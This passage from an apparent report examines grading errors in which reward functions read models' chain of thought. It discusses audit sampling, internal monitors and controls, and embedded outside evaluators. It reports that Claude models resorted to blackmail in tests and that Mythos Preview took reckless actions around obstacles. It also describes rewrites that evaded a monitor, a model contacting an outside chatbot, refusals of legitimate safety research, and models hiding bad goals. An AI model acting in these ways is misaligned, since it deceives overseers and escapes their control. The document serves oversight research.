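episodes in which the reasoning alone determined the score. If r is 1 in 10,000 and N is 50 million, that is 5,000 episodes. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this scaling but has not tested it. OpenAI did not publish the real value of N, because the scale of its training is commercially sensitive.

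The review also describes one way the score could stay constant while the model hid something important. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had marked it down only in those cases. Since the grader scored 1.5% of episodes, this would have happened in 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of the total, or about 1 in 67,000. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might have learned to stop mentioning the desire without changing its reasoning in any other way, and the difference might not have shown up in any of the 13 evaluations.

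Redwood's reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that something like this happened. OpenAI's staff considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. Even if it did happen, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main harm would be losing a warning that the model had a bad goal, and later models trained on its output might inherit the problem.

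OpenAI also cited separate experiments in which it deliberately let graders read the reasoning. The properties it measured did not change, and all but one of the experiments exposed more episodes to graders than the accident had in any released model. This is strong evidence about the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may change some habits much faster than others, and Redwood would like to see the experiments repeated with rare admissions of bad intent.

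How convincing this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found the report very reasonable if unstated facts favoured the company, but "absolutely not convincing" if the evidence had been selected to reassure people. After Redwood's first draft, OpenAI added answers to the most important questions, which made the report easier to assess but did not give outsiders the underlying data.

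Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this error. Training on older models' output, or rewarding only the final answers, can also affect the chain of thought, and either may have mattered more than the error, which affected 1.5% of episodes. If a model's reasoning had become less informative, even a perfect record of what the graders read would not rule out these other explanations.

### Finding the error with a sample

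After Anthropic's disclosure, critics pointed out that reading 100 randomly chosen inputs to the reward functions could have revealed the error. As with randomly replayed training steps, if a share s of all inputs contains the chain of thought, the probability that none of k randomly chosen inputs contains it is (1 − s)^k.

The table applies this formula to the shares in the two disclosures and to the much smaller error in Opus 4.6, assuming that error is exactly 0.01%.

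| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 100 inputs miss the error | Inputs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02%, or about 1 in 4,000 | 36 |
| 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

A person could check 100 inputs in a few hours if told to look for reasoning that shouldn't be there. Nobody can read 30,000 that carefully, but a program can search them for the text of the corresponding chains of thought.

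Sampling purely at random also wastes effort, because Anthropic's error was in the code of particular environments. An auditor could instead take one or two inputs from every environment. If an environment always passes the reasoning to its reward function, a single input will show this, however small the environment's share of training. An environment that does so only occasionally would need a larger sample. The company would also have to repeat the check whenever it added an environment or changed the scoring code.

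Another check is to replace only the reasoning in a saved episode and see whether the score changes. A program can run this check on every environment without anyone reading the text. Language models used as graders may give the same answer different scores from run to run, so the check must be repeated enough to distinguish a real effect from this variation. It can also miss a grader that reacts only to rare content, such as an admission of cheating, if neither version of the reasoning contains any. Reading the grader's inputs is a better way to find out whether it had access to the reasoning, but replacing the reasoning helps show whether that access affected the scores.

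### Faults that the training data would not show

Anthropic's risk update sorts the possible causes of misalignment by whether a careful reader of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data could find them. Three causes should be visible in that data. Training may directly reward a bad behaviour, such as writing code that recognises the tests, it may reward a narrow fault that then spreads to other situations, or poisoned examples may plant a backdoor.

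Anthropic lists three causes that such a reader would miss:

- **Pretraining.** The model picks up a bad behaviour from its original text, and later training does not suppress it enough. The company thinks this is why some Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests.
- **Unbalanced data.** Harmless-looking examples are out of balance as a set. In one case, an imbalance between two safety datasets had made a model refuse legitimate requests for help with AI safety research if they were written in a certain style.
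- **Deception.** The model has bad aims and deliberately produces harmless-looking work during training.

Anthropic considers the first two less dangerous currently, because it expects the resulting behaviour to be inconsistent rather than part of a plan. It also thinks that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would probably leave some signs if it were deceptive. Both are judgments about current models, and the second becomes weaker as models get better at keeping secrets.

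Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless actions to get around obstacles, and Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. Monitors had noticed loosely similar behaviour in training, but the company could not tell how it would carry over to real work. Anthropic now attributes the recklessness mainly to accidental generalisation, which it would not expect to see directly in the training data.

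The grading error does not fit neatly into either group. An episode's transcript contains the task, the reasoning, the actions and perhaps the score, but it can look the same whether or not the scoring code read the reasoning.

### The companies' internal controls

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training environments for ways to win a reward by cheating and for instructions that did not match what the reward function scored. It found many faults, but it has not measured how many it missed and knows that some got through. A separate check for environments that might reward seeking power found nothing concerning.

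Monitors read the episodes during training. When Anthropic tested a key part of this system on realistic examples of cheating, it caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. One of the cheats it missed was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite never brought an example below the alarm threshold, but with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below it. The company considers this test unrealistically difficult because it does not train its models against the monitor. These monitors look for bad behaviour by the model, which can behave well even when the scoring code reads text it should not.

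Anthropic also added a 24-hour alignment review between training and use. According to its *System Card* (2026), it held the first such review before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to staff on 24 February. The model passed, and the reckless actions became known afterwards. In its risk update, Anthropic concedes that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security show a standard of rigour that would be too low for more capable models.

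OpenAI relies mainly on the detection system that found its error to guard against a repeat. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed more broadly that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that as an aspiration.

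OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. During training and again before release, OpenAI tests how easy the model is to monitor. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the advisory group decides.

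Most of the other measures are meant to contain a misbehaving model and would not have prevented the grading error. For example, research models train without internet access, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures depend on someone noticing a problem and acting on it. On 20 September, monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model had found a way to contact an outside chatbot, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. A grader that reads the wrong text does not trigger such an alert. The regular monitorability tests might detect a large effect of such an error, but they had shown no clear change in the models OpenAI investigated in May.

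### What an outsider could check

Someone with only the weights of GPT-5.4 Thinking or Mythos Preview could not tell which text the graders had read. Outsiders therefore have to trust the companies about both disclosures, although neither company had an obvious reason to invent an embarrassing mistake. A company that reports no such error is harder to assess, since it may have checked carefully or not checked at all.

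A company could make that claim testable by saving every input to its reward functions and publishing hashes of the log as training proceeds. An auditor would later choose inputs at random, and the company would reveal them along with the reasoning from the same episodes. The hashes would not stop the company from leaving inputs out, so the auditor would also have to match the log against the scores used in training. This would establish whether the sampled inputs contained the reasoning. It would take much less work than proving the whole run, and the company would reveal only a small part of its data.

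The effect on the model is harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI has released code for its monitorability score and part of its test suite, but not the tests that rely on private or restricted data. The tests also require the full chain of thought, which some companies do not show to outsiders. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, which nobody outside the company could afford to do.

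Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development, and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Anthropic pledged to provide this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge on 12 September. In November OpenAI named Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce for a first phase (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

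Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what it was not allowed to see. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. The claim that no grader read the chain of thought would suit this approach well.

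The pilot offers less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as apparently much more restrictive than employee-level access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agrees that it falls short of the pledge but welcomes the choice of evaluators. The evaluators' ability to find errors like those of April and May depends on whether they can read the inputs to the reward functions and choose the samples themselves. If OpenAI chooses the samples, they could confirm an error the company already knows about but would have little chance of finding a new one.
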